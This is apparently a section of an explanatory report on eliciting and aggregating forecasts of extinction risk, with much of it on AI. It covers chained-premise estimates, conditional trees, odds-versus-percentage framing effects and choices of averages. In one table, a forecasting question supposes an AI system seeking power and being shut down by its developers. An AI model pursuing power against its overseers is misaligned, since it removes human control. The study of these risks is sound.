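The superforecasters also gave an overall probability that all six premises are true. The median was 1%, about five times the 0.2% that comes from multiplying their median estimates for each premise. Taking medians can create such a gap on its own, so the gap does not by itself show that multiplying produces lower estimates than asking directly. Suppose three people judge two steps. The first says 20% and 90%, the second says 90% and 20%, and the third says 20% for both. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But the three people's own products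 are 18%, 18% and 4%, and the median of those is 18%, more than four times as high, even though each person multiplied correctly.

In the first round, in September 2022, the gap was reversed. The median overall estimate was 0.3%, while the medians for the six steps multiplied to about 0.9%. More than half of the 21 forecasters in that round gave an overall estimate that was the product of their own six answers, apart from rounding. Two others gave overall estimates of 5% and 15%, far above their products, but each matched that forecaster's answer on the fifth step, so they may have misread the question. Since many of the overall estimates were themselves products, the exercise is poor evidence about how direct estimates differ from multiplied ones.

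The superforecasters also answered a question that did not use the six premises. Assuming that AGI exists by 2070, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from losing control of it at 6%. They gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so these medians imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. That is compatible with a risk of 1% by 2070, since the deadline is 130 years later.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response, because the written reviews hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on events this far off. But he accepted that their lower estimates should reduce his confidence if higher ones would have raised it.

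### Does multiplying give too low a figure, or asking directly too high a one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people should avoid long chains of steps. He calls using them the "multiple-stage fallacy", and his main example is a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. Once Trump had passed the first four, his chance was 25% by the same reasoning but 74% on prediction markets.

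Yudkowsky describes three ways in which multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can give too low an estimate. One is that people don't fully condition each probability on the earlier stages having happened. A forecaster asked about the fifth stage should imagine a world in which Trump has already won four times, and in that world the forecaster was probably wrong about how popular Trump is. Even people who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it.

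People also avoid extreme probabilities, and the effect builds up along a chain. If ten steps each have a 95% chance, all ten will happen about 60% of the time. A cautious person who writes 80% for each gets 11%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. The chain may also leave out other routes to the outcome. Carlsmith accepts this about his own argument, since a developer might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases.

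The software engineer Jeff Kaufman defended the method. His estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work was another of Yudkowsky's examples. Kaufman said that his probabilities were conditional and that the other routes people had suggested were much less likely. He also wanted to see more cases of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. This is reasonable, because Yudkowsky chose the Trump forecast after it had begun to look wrong, and a chain that gave a good answer would have drawn less attention. A commenter on the post quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used such chains all the time. But those forecasters were predicting events a few months or years away and could learn from their mistakes.

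Defenders of chains also argue that the direct question has its own bias. A person asked outright about an AI catastrophe may picture one vivid sequence of events and judge how believable it sounds, without noticing how many separate things have to happen. Carlsmith similarly warns that forecasting the conclusion directly "risks hiding conjunctiveness", the need for every condition to hold. If a burglar must open ten locks, with an independent 90% chance of opening each, the chance of opening all ten is only 35%, which is lower than many people would guess. The ESPAI results fit this account, since researchers gave a higher average probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction through AI in general.

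But people may guess too high in the lock problem because of a habit that usually works. Van Gelder (2016) suggests in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people supposedly fail to multiply. In ordinary life, steps are rarely independent. A burglar who has opened nine locks is probably good at opening locks, and so is more likely to open the tenth than the first.

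A forecaster can also break up an event in a way that makes it look too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests that this can happen when the forecaster lists many alternative routes, any one of which would be enough. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total of just under 10%, but if the forecaster hesitates to write anything below 5%, the total comes to 40%. The same problem arises when survival requires a chain of successes. If there are six conditions for survival and each gets a reassuring-sounding 80%, humanity's chance of surviving comes to 26%.

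The direction of the error therefore depends partly on which outcome the forecaster has broken into steps. Carlsmith tried to check this by rewriting his argument with three premises instead of six, and then in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and got a risk of about 5% each time. He didn't think the check showed much, because he had grown used to the six premises and had deliberately kept his numbers consistent. He also points out that a bias in one method doesn't make the alternative better. Neither side has measured how large these errors are when people judge events like extinction, so it isn't safe to raise a published estimate because it came from a chain, or lower one because it didn't.

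### Conditional trees

A conditional tree avoids omitting routes by including both answers to every question. It starts with a possible event, such as an AI system killing a million people by 2050. The forecaster estimates the chance of extinction if the event happens and if it doesn't, then averages the two, weighting each by the probability of that outcome. The cruxes in the adversarial collaboration work the same way. The overall estimate therefore includes extinction without the event, which a chain would leave out.

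McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this structure in *Conditional Trees* to look for events that would change people's minds about AI. From May 2022 to October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named warning signs that might appear by certain dates, typically 2030, 2050 and 2070, and said how much each would change their estimate. A sign had to have at least a 10% chance of appearing, given any earlier signs in the tree. The interviewers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

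The team turned these suggestions into 75 questions with precise criteria. For example, one expert's concern about people losing their freedom became a question about whether AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The team used their answers, along with those of five colleagues standing in for concerned experts, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and eleven experts each answered a random selection.

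McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its "value of information", the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the person's probability of extinction. Entropy is zero when the person is certain and largest when p is 50%.

One superforecaster, for example, put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. This person gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would deprive many people of their freedom by 2030, and a 10% chance of extinction if that happened. Half of the total risk (0.5% × 10%, or 0.05%) came from this scenario, so the estimate would fall to about 0.05% if it didn't happen. The question scored 25%, although the forecaster considered the scenario very unlikely.

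The table gives the average scores for the five questions that superforecasters found most informative, followed by the two that experts did.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over 1 million people, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems prevent many people from using their money, voting or moving freely | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
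| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| An expert panel concludes that extinction-level pathogens will soon be practical and cheap to make | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on computing for AI is high, experts find alignment very difficult and politicians pay too little attention to safety | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
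| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned, according to tests and expert opinion | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters would learn most from AI harming people, and experts would learn most from whether anyone had solved the alignment problem. The adversarial collaboration found a similar pattern, but the same eight superforecasters took part in it, so it isn't independent confirmation. The averages are also sensitive to individual answers. One superforecaster scored the question about lost freedom at 25%, which accounts for most of the group's 3.6% average. The other seven averaged only about 0.5%. Each expert figure comes from four to six people.

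McCaslin and colleagues also compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The comparison favoured their questions, because they had chosen most of the 13 for doing well in the first round, which included some of the same superforecasters. The popular questions had been selected only for attracting many users.

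Seven of the superforecasters later estimated the risk of extinction under each of the 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions. If all four bad events happened, their average estimate would rise from 0.94% to about 10%. This is still below the experts' average of 17%, which didn't assume any of the events.

The starting figure of 0.94% was much higher than the 0.25% average from the main survey, mostly because two people had raised their estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either events in the intervening months or thinking through the scenarios could have changed their minds. If it was thinking through the scenarios, then breaking the future into parts made extinction seem more likely to these two people.

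## Experiments that change the wording or the answer scale

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording or format that logically should not matter. The largest one reported in research on extinction came from a new answer scale combined with a list of examples, which changed the median estimate in a public sample by a factor of 750,000. Thinking through scenarios may have raised two superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction about fourfold.

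### Percentages against odds

The XPT's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the tournament. Answering in percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten probabilities for comparison. These included the chance that a fair coin lands on tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). People then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X".

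When people answered in odds instead of percentages, the median for extinction from any cause fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million. Some accounts mistakenly give 1 in 30 million as the figure for extinction from any cause. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in percentages and half of it in odds, so people seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how the risks compared but very little sense of how large either one was.

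The odds format and the examples were introduced together, so nobody gave a percentage after seeing the examples or gave odds without seeing them. People also gave odds only after they had already answered once, and they may have thought about extinction in between.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about whether the examples or the odds affected the answers more. One suspected the examples, because many of them were very unlikely events. Another expected odds to lower the answers even with few examples, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections. To that reader, 0.1% feels like a low estimate, while the equivalent 1 in 1,000 feels like a high one.

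Spencer Greenberg's two polls from 2017 give a little evidence that a list with some very small options can be enough to produce a very small median, but that it doesn't always do so. Both samples chose from the same list, and their medians were 1% and 1 in 10 million.

Changing the description of the event seems to matter much less than changing the scale. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* compared "go extinct" with "be wiped out" in 2018. The comparison was too weak to rule out a small difference, but it would easily have detected one close in size to the drop in the XPT's sample.

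### How a scale can change the answer

Anchoring can happen even when the number people see is plainly irrelevant. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

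People also treat an answer scale as a hint, because they assume its designer knew what the usual answers were. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day in *Response Scales* (1985). When the highest option was "more than two and a half hours", 16% chose it. When the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", 38% reported watching more than that.

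For someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely, a scale from 0 to 100 would push the answer up in both ways, and the XPT's list of rare events would push it down. The median of 1 in 15 million is just below the chance of a newborn becoming president, 1 in 10 million, much as 5% is near the bottom of a percentage scale. Many people may have meant both times that extinction belongs with the least likely things on the page.

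But the examples may also have helped people report the same belief more accurately. Someone who has never had to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million could learn from the lightning figure what such numbers mean. The median would fall whether the examples misled people or helped them, so the size of the drop doesn't show which happened.

Scales that include tiny probabilities can also bias answers. *The Improbability Scale* proposes describing an event of probability p by the number −log₁₀ p, so that 5% becomes 1.3 and 1 in 15 million becomes 7.2. The scale is meant for explaining risks to the public, and the paper does not test it on respondents. If a pollster used it as an answer scale from 0 to 10, a person with no opinion who chose the middle would be giving extinction a probability of 1 in 100,000, compared with 50% on a percentage scale.

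Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, argue that many people who write "50" are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty" and mean that they don't know. They found that people wrote it more often in an open blank than on a scale with printed numbers. These answers push extinction estimates up, but they affect the mean far more than the median. If 15 people in 100 write 50% because they don't know, they add 7.5 percentage points to the mean. Removing them would shift the median only from about the 50th lowest answer to the 43rd.

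Rounding can make an estimate too low or too high. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.01% but feels obliged to give a whole number must choose between 0% and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. Someone who answers in multiples of five must choose between 0% and 5%.

Estimates also tend to grow when a researcher splits an event into parts. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) explain this in *Support Theory* by proposing that people judge a description of an event rather than the event itself, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. In one of their experiments, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Those who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%, while those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave averages that added up to 73%. For unnatural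 causes, the average was 32% for the whole and the parts added up to 53%. The parts of both categories therefore added up to 126% of all deaths.

By the same logic, separate estimates for AI, nuclear war and pandemics should add up to more than the answer to a single question about extinction. Naming one vivid route to disaster should also raise the estimate for it, which fits the higher mean estimate that ESPAI respondents gave for extinction through loss of control. Conversely, estimates of extinction should fall if a survey listed ways humanity might avoid disaster, such as regulation, technical progress or slow development.

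People who know little about a subject also tend to spread probability evenly over the possibilities they have in mind. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (2003), Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week. That wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day or that it won't, and an even split gives each 1/2. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which brings seven days to mind and gives each 1/7. The first group's answers leaned towards 1/2 and the second group's towards 1/7.

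A question about whether AI will cause extinction has two possible answers, so a tendency to split probability evenly between the options would pull estimates towards 50%. On the ESPAI question that offers five outcomes, the same tendency would pull them towards 20%. Both effects would raise the estimates of people who think extinction unlikely, but the pull towards 50% is stronger. This could help explain why the researchers' mean was higher on the general extinction question than for the "extremely bad" outcome.

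A simple model shows how strong the pull toward the even split would have to be to explain the whole difference. Suppose that every answer is a weighted average of the even split and the respondent's own opinion, and that the average opinion is the same for both questions. The 2023 means of 16.2% and 9% then require a weight of 24% on the even split and an average opinion of about 5.5%. That weight is conceivable, but the true weight could be much smaller because the two questions also differ in what they ask people to assume and in how bad the outcome has to be.

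### Tests on quantities with known values

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk, but researchers can test the same kinds of questions on quantities whose true values are known. In *Judged Lethality* (1983), Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked four groups of people how deadly various illnesses were. One group estimated the number of deaths per 100,000 people with the illness. Another was told how many people had the illness and estimated how many of them died. A third estimated how many people survived for each one who died, and a fourth was told how many had died and estimated how many survived. The table converts all answers to deaths per 100,000 cases. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the influence of extremely high answers.

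| Illness | Deaths per 100,000 cases | Total deaths, given the number of cases | Survivors for each death | Total survivors, given the number of deaths | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Heart attacks | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |
| Cancer | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 | 37,500 |

For each illness, the highest estimate is between 85 and 210 times the lowest, although all four groups were judging the same death rate. The ranking is much more stable. In every format, people correctly judged influenza to be the least deadly of the four illnesses and diabetes the next least deadly. In the XPT's public sample, relative judgments were also fairly steady while the level of the estimates was not. Opinion polls likewise differ far less on the order of the risks than on their size.

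The question about survivors for each death is the closest to "1 in X", because the respondent fills in a single number that gets larger as the risk gets smaller. People answered about 600 survivors per death for cancer and 3,800 for influenza, when the true figures were roughly 2 and 100,000. They put cancer's death rate more than 200 times too low and influenza's 26 times too high, so the question did not consistently produce low estimates. Without examples, people seem to have given numbers in the hundreds or thousands whatever the illness. This is weak evidence that the examples strongly influenced the 15 million in the XPT's follow-up, though people may also be more willing to write an enormous number for extinction than for a familiar disease.

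Some people also misread odds. In *Patients' Understanding of Medical Risks* (1999), David Grimes and Gillian Snively asked 633 women which of two risks was greater. When the risks were given per 1,000 women, 73% answered correctly, compared with 56% when they were given as "1 in" some number. A respondent who makes this mistake might write a larger number after "1 in" to express a greater risk.

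Errors in percentages are more predictable, because people overestimate small quantities. In January 2022, YouGov asked two samples of 1,000 US adult citizens to estimate how common various groups were. On average, they estimated that 21% of Americans were transgender and 20% had incomes above $1 million. The true figures were about 1% or less. They also underestimated many large groups. Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, considers the survey's sampling decent, so unrepresentative respondents probably don't explain the errors.

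*Teen Expectations for Significant Life Events* (Fischhoff, Parker and colleagues, 2000) analysed a national US survey in which 15- and 16-year-olds gave the percentage chance that they would die within the next year. The average answer was about 19%, while the true figure is below 0.1%. Some of the gap probably comes from teenagers who answered 50% because they had no idea.

These errors are large, but far smaller than the gap in the XPT's public sample. If the 5% for extinction were 200 times too high, as the teenagers' average was, the corrected figure would be 1 in 4,000. That is still almost 4,000 times higher than 1 in 15 million. So known errors with percentages don't justify treating the odds answers as the public's real opinion. Those answers could still be its real opinion, though, because nobody in these tests was judging an event as rare as 1 in a million.

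The median respondent's figure of 1 in 15 million may also be too low. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over the next century. This is one of the few such risks that scientists can estimate from physical evidence. Even if only a tenth of those catastrophes meant extinction, the chance of extinction from asteroids and comets by 2100 would be about 1 in 13 million, which is higher than the median respondent's figure for all causes together, including nuclear war and AI.

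Another approach is to keep percentages and enlarge the bottom of the scale. *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2000) presented a scale from 0% to 100% with a magnifying glass drawn over the lowest part. The glass spreads the range from 0% to 1% logarithmically, so each step down is a tenth of the one before. Respondents can mark a chance of 1 in 10,000 without writing a decimal, and they still see the ordinary range next to it. This scale pushes respondents towards tiny answers less than a list of rare events does.

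Logarithmic scales can distort forecasts when people are unsure. In *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), forecasters used such a scale to draw curves showing how likely they thought different outcomes were. The curves looked reasonable on the logarithmic scale, but after conversion to ordinary numbers they leaned heavily towards high values. The distortion grew for later dates, where people were less certain. Forecasts drawn on an ordinary scale showed very little distortion.

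Those forecasters were estimating the size of an outbreak, but a similar problem would affect estimates of the probability of extinction. Suppose someone thinks three theories about AI are equally plausible, and that they imply extinction risks of 10%, 0.01% and 0.00001%. The correct overall probability is the average of the three, about 3.3%. On a logarithmic scale, however, 0.01% is halfway between the other two, so it would be natural to mark that, and the answer would be more than 300 times too low. A careful person could make this mistake in any format, but a scale that shows every factor of ten as an equal step makes it more tempting.

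### Can "5%" stand for "very unlikely"?

The XPT result led some people to doubt the 5% median in ESPAI as well. They argue that many researchers have no number in mind, only the view that extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely, so these researchers write a percentage that sounds low when asked for one. If they had been asked for odds instead, they might have written 1 in a million.

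Katja Grace replies to this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that someone whose real guess was 0.0001%, but who felt they had to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many researchers also wrote 10% or more. She thinks it would be strange if those answers were also attempts to express tiny probabilities, or if they were sincere but hardly anyone really believed the risk was around 5%.

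Her point about whole numbers applies to people who round a precise guess, but less well to people who start from words. The US intelligence community's directive on analytic standards matches phrases to percentages, assigning 1–5% to "almost no chance" and 5–20% to "very unlikely". A researcher who thinks there is almost no chance of extinction could therefore write 5% and be consistent with the directive.

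Her point about the higher answers is stronger, at least for the people who gave them, because nobody writes 30% to mean one in a million. But a group could include both people who sincerely believe the risk is substantial and people who write 5% to dismiss it. The superforecasters' answers in the XPT were spread even more widely than that.

Grace adds that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the XPT effect only once, and that even if it is common, the lower answers might not be more reliable. Both points are fair. She also argues that if a few examples of rare events could permanently lower people's estimates, those who had thought more about the subject should give lower figures, because they would already have come across such examples. In ESPAI they give similar or somewhat higher figures, though that may be because people who were already worried thought more about the subject.

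The dispute matters much more for the median than for the mean. In 2023, at most 59% of researchers answered below 10% on any version of the extinction question, and most of those wrote 5% or less. If all of them meant zero, the median would fall to zero, but the mean on the general question would only fall from 16.2% to about 13%. Grace wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but she points out that correcting them would leave the median unchanged and barely affect the mean. The mean would fall substantially only if the high answers were wrong too, for instance if many of the people who wrote 50% meant that they didn't know.

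### Are experts and superforecasters less affected?

A staff member of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the team had been surprised by the size of the effect in the public survey but thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants less. Most of the experts already had considered views, so the format was less likely to influence them. Superforecasters are also used to working with probabilities and should be less easily misled by a switch from percentages to odds.

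The XPT's own forecasts support this to some extent. Its participants answered in a percentage box, yet both groups' median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2030 were far below 1%. Good forecasters also seem able to make fine distinctions. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which tracks the risk of mass killings, describes a study of geopolitical forecasts by Barbara Mellers, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues. Replacing the forecasts with a few broad categories made them less accurate, and the most accurate forecasters lost the most accuracy. Precision was especially valuable for very rare events, but this skill may not extend to chances near 1 in a million.

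The staff member's argument about experts applies less well to ESPAI. The XPT's experts had chosen to spend months on these questions, whereas many ESPAI respondents had hardly thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Most of them are probably closer to the public in this respect. They are more numerate than the public, but their forecasts of high-level machine intelligence still moved by 17 years when AI Impacts changed the format.

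Experts in other fields are also sensitive to the answer scale, even when they judge the kind of event they deal with at work. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists summaries of real cases and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. Clinicians whose scale offered finer divisions among small probabilities gave lower estimates. The difference persisted when they answered in frequencies (so many patients out of 100) and when they received instruction in making such judgements.

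*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a milder case, in which specialists in oesophageal cancer marked probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They felt uncomfortable with so few labels to guide them, and when they marked several probabilities on the same line, they seemed to space the marks to look pleasing.

None of this shows how much experts' estimates of extinction would change. No experiment from 2024 to 2026 appears to have randomly assigned AI researchers, nuclear experts or superforecasters to give the probability of extinction in different formats. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) comes fairly close in design. In it, 1,147 people answered the same questions twice, several surveys apart, once by giving probabilities and once by giving quantiles, the values that a quantity has a stated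 chance of staying below. Comparing each person's two sets of answers separates the effect of the format from differences between people. But the participants were recruited online, and the questions concerned ordinary quantities, not rare disasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2023 that it was working on better ways to ask about low probabilities. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a reader's comment on these plans, suggests asking in steps. Respondents would first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. Researchers could also show respondents what their answers imply and let them revise. For example, someone who gave 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for extinction from natural pandemics would be told that they had attributed 80% of the biological risk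 to natural pandemics. Asking in steps doesn't require respondents to know how dangerous a comparison risk such as lightning is, but the list of ranges has to end somewhere, and respondents might treat the endpoint as a hint about the answer.

The same comment argues that when people make mistakes in reporting tiny probabilities, they mostly report them too high. People rarely think about chances as small as 1 in 100 million, so they are more likely to write 1 in 100,000 when they mean 1 in 100 million than the reverse. If so, even the superforecasters' medians could be higher than what they actually believe. The clinicians' answers fit this, since they fell when the scale offered more small values, but nobody knows whether the lower answers were more accurate.

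Even a small format effect among experts could change how they compare with superforecasters in the XPT. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. If odds and examples lowered the experts' median by a factor of ten, a small fraction of the drop among the public, and left the superforecasters' median unchanged, the experts would be at 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters. If both medians fell by the same factor, the experts' median would still be about eight times the superforecasters'.

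## How answers are summarised and reported

A researcher has to summarise many answers as one number. Suppose five people put the probability of extinction at 0.0001%, 0.01%, 1%, 10% and 50%. One newspaper could correctly report the median, 1%, another the mean, 12.2%, and a third the geometric mean of the odds, which corresponds to a probability of 0.26%.

### Three averages of the same answers

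The 1% is the median, and the 12.2% is the mean, the sum of the answers divided by five. The 0.26% is the geometric mean of odds, converted back into a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and 10% to odds of 1/9. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. For answers p₁ to pₙ, the pooled odds O and the pooled probability P are therefore:

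O = [p₁/(1 − p₁) × … × pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

P = O/(1 + O)

In the example, the five odds multiply to about 1.12 × 10⁻¹³. The fifth root is about 0.00257, so P is about 0.26%, or 1 in 390.

The mean depends almost entirely on the two highest answers, which make up 60 of the 61 percentage points in the sum. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to a tenfold change in any answer, including the lowest. If the lowest answer were ten thousand times smaller, the mean would stay at 12.2%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to about 0.04%.

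This method multiplies the odds together, so a single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero, whatever the other answers are. An analyst can leave the zero out or replace it with a tiny number, and the table shows the effect of each choice.

| Lowest of the five answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001%, as in the example | 1% | 12.2% | 0.26% |
| 0% | 1% | 12.2% | 0% |
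| 0%, and the analyst leaves it out | 5.5% | 15.3% | 1.8% |
| 0%, and the analyst replaces it with 1 in a quadrillion | 1% | 12.2% | 0.004% |

Leaving out the zero excludes the most sceptical of the five people and raises all three figures. Replacing it keeps that person in, but the result then depends on a number the analyst made up. Large surveys nearly always have this problem. For instance, some ESPAI respondents answered 0%, so the survey's geometric mean of odds is zero unless someone removes or changes their answers.

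### The case for each average

AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute usually report medians first. Because a median is the middle answer, a few careless answers can't move it far, but it also doesn't reflect how high the high answers are.

Medians work badly when respondents divide 100% among several outcomes. Suppose three people forecast whether AI progress will be slow, moderate or rapid, and each gives 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome 26.8%, which adds up to about 80%. The means are 33.3% each and add up to 100%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports means on such questions for this reason, and medians elsewhere. The panel, known as LEAP, consists of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research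 Institute has surveyed since June 2025.

A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, raises the same objection to the geometric mean of odds and argues for the mean. Rescaling the three figures of 26.8% to add up to 100% would raise the probability of slow progress to 33.3% merely because someone had also asked about the other two outcomes.

The post also describes a situation in which the mean is exactly right. One expert has taken account of all the evidence, the others have nothing to add, and nobody can tell which expert is which. Each figure is then equally likely to be the right one. In the five-person example, there would be a one in five chance that the right figure is 50%, which alone is enough to put the risk at 10%. The mean also has the advantage that one unreliable person can't move it far in a large group, while a single extremely small answer can pull the geometric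 mean of odds arbitrarily close to zero.

The mean can still be badly wrong when the event is very rare. A commenter on the post imagines asking ten people for the chance of winning the lottery with random numbers. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket seem well worth buying. We can't tell from the answers alone whether extinction is like the lottery, with a tiny true probability and a few people whose estimates are far too high, or like the case of the one well-informed expert.

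Some evidence for the geometric mean of odds comes from forecasts whose outcomes are known. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues tested several methods on the forecasts of 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and found the geometric mean of odds more accurate than the mean or the median. On about 850 resolved questions from Metaculus, the average squared error was lowest for the geometric mean of odds, at 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Those differences are small, and the Metaculus forecasts ran only from 1% to 99%, so the results are weak evidence about how to combine answers like 0.0001%.

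There is also a mathematical argument for the geometric mean of odds. Suppose the five people in the example learn something that triples each person's odds. The geometric mean triples too, so it makes no difference whether the analyst averages before or after the news. With the mean, averaging first and then tripling the odds gives 29%, while tripling everyone's odds first gives 21%. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2020) prove that, under certain assumptions, geometric averaging gives the same probability that a Bayesian would reach after hearing the others' opinions. When everyone starts from the same prior, the mean can't do this except in trivial cases.

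But sometimes no average is right, because the correct figure depends on how much evidence people share. The forum post gives the example of two experts who both start at 50% and fall to 25% after seeing different, independent evidence. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by three, so together the two pieces divide them by nine, and someone who knows about both should say 10%. If the experts had instead started at 10% and risen to 25%, the right figure would be 50%. Any average of the experts' answers would be 25% in both cases.

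Nobody knows how much the people who answer questions about extinction rely on the same evidence. A median of their answers is therefore best read as a description of the group, not as the group's best estimate of the risk. The same is true of the mean, which can depend mostly on the opinions of a few people.

### Disagreement within a group

The XPT's forecasts show how much the choice of average matters. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) pools the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100 and calculates all three averages. Grilo first converted each forecast into the constant yearly risk that would produce it over 78 years, so 1% became about 0.013% a year. He left out forecasts of exactly zero. The fifth column below gives the 95th percentile, which only 5% of forecasts exceeded, divided by the 5th.

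| Cause of extinction | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | 95th percentile divided by 5th | Forecasts of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.029% | 0.165% | 0.014% | 67,600 | 5 of 157 |
| AI | 0.013% | 0.120% | 0.0055% | 489,000 | 7 of 163 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.0013% | 0.021% | 0.00094% | 5,760 | 10 of 161 |
| Natural causes, except natural pathogens | 0.00006% | 0.0084% | 0.00005% | 66,500 | 9 of 159 |

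The mean is 22 times the geometric mean of odds for AI and 179 times for natural causes. The highest forecast for natural causes was 0.885% a year, which comes to 50% over the whole period. That one answer accounts for about 70% of the mean. The forecaster may have meant it, but many people also write 50% when they have no idea.

AI's share of the total risk also depends on which average is used. The figure for AI is 73% of the figure for all causes when comparing means, 45% when comparing medians and 40% when comparing geometric means of odds. A journalist could therefore use the same data to report either that forecasters attribute most of the risk to AI or that they attribute less than half of it to AI.

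Individual forecasters differed far more than the averages did. Converted back to the whole period, the middle 90% of nonzero forecasts for extinction from AI run from about one in a million to 37%. The AI experts' median was only eight times the superforecasters', far too small a gap to explain that range, so most of the disagreement must be within the groups.

The 29 AI experts' forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were closer together than those of the superforecasters, whose highest forecast was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero one. All but two of the experts gave a probability between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The experts' forecasts for 2030, however, spanned about ten orders of magnitude. Such ranges depend on the two most extreme forecasts in each group, so percentiles are a safer measure of spread.

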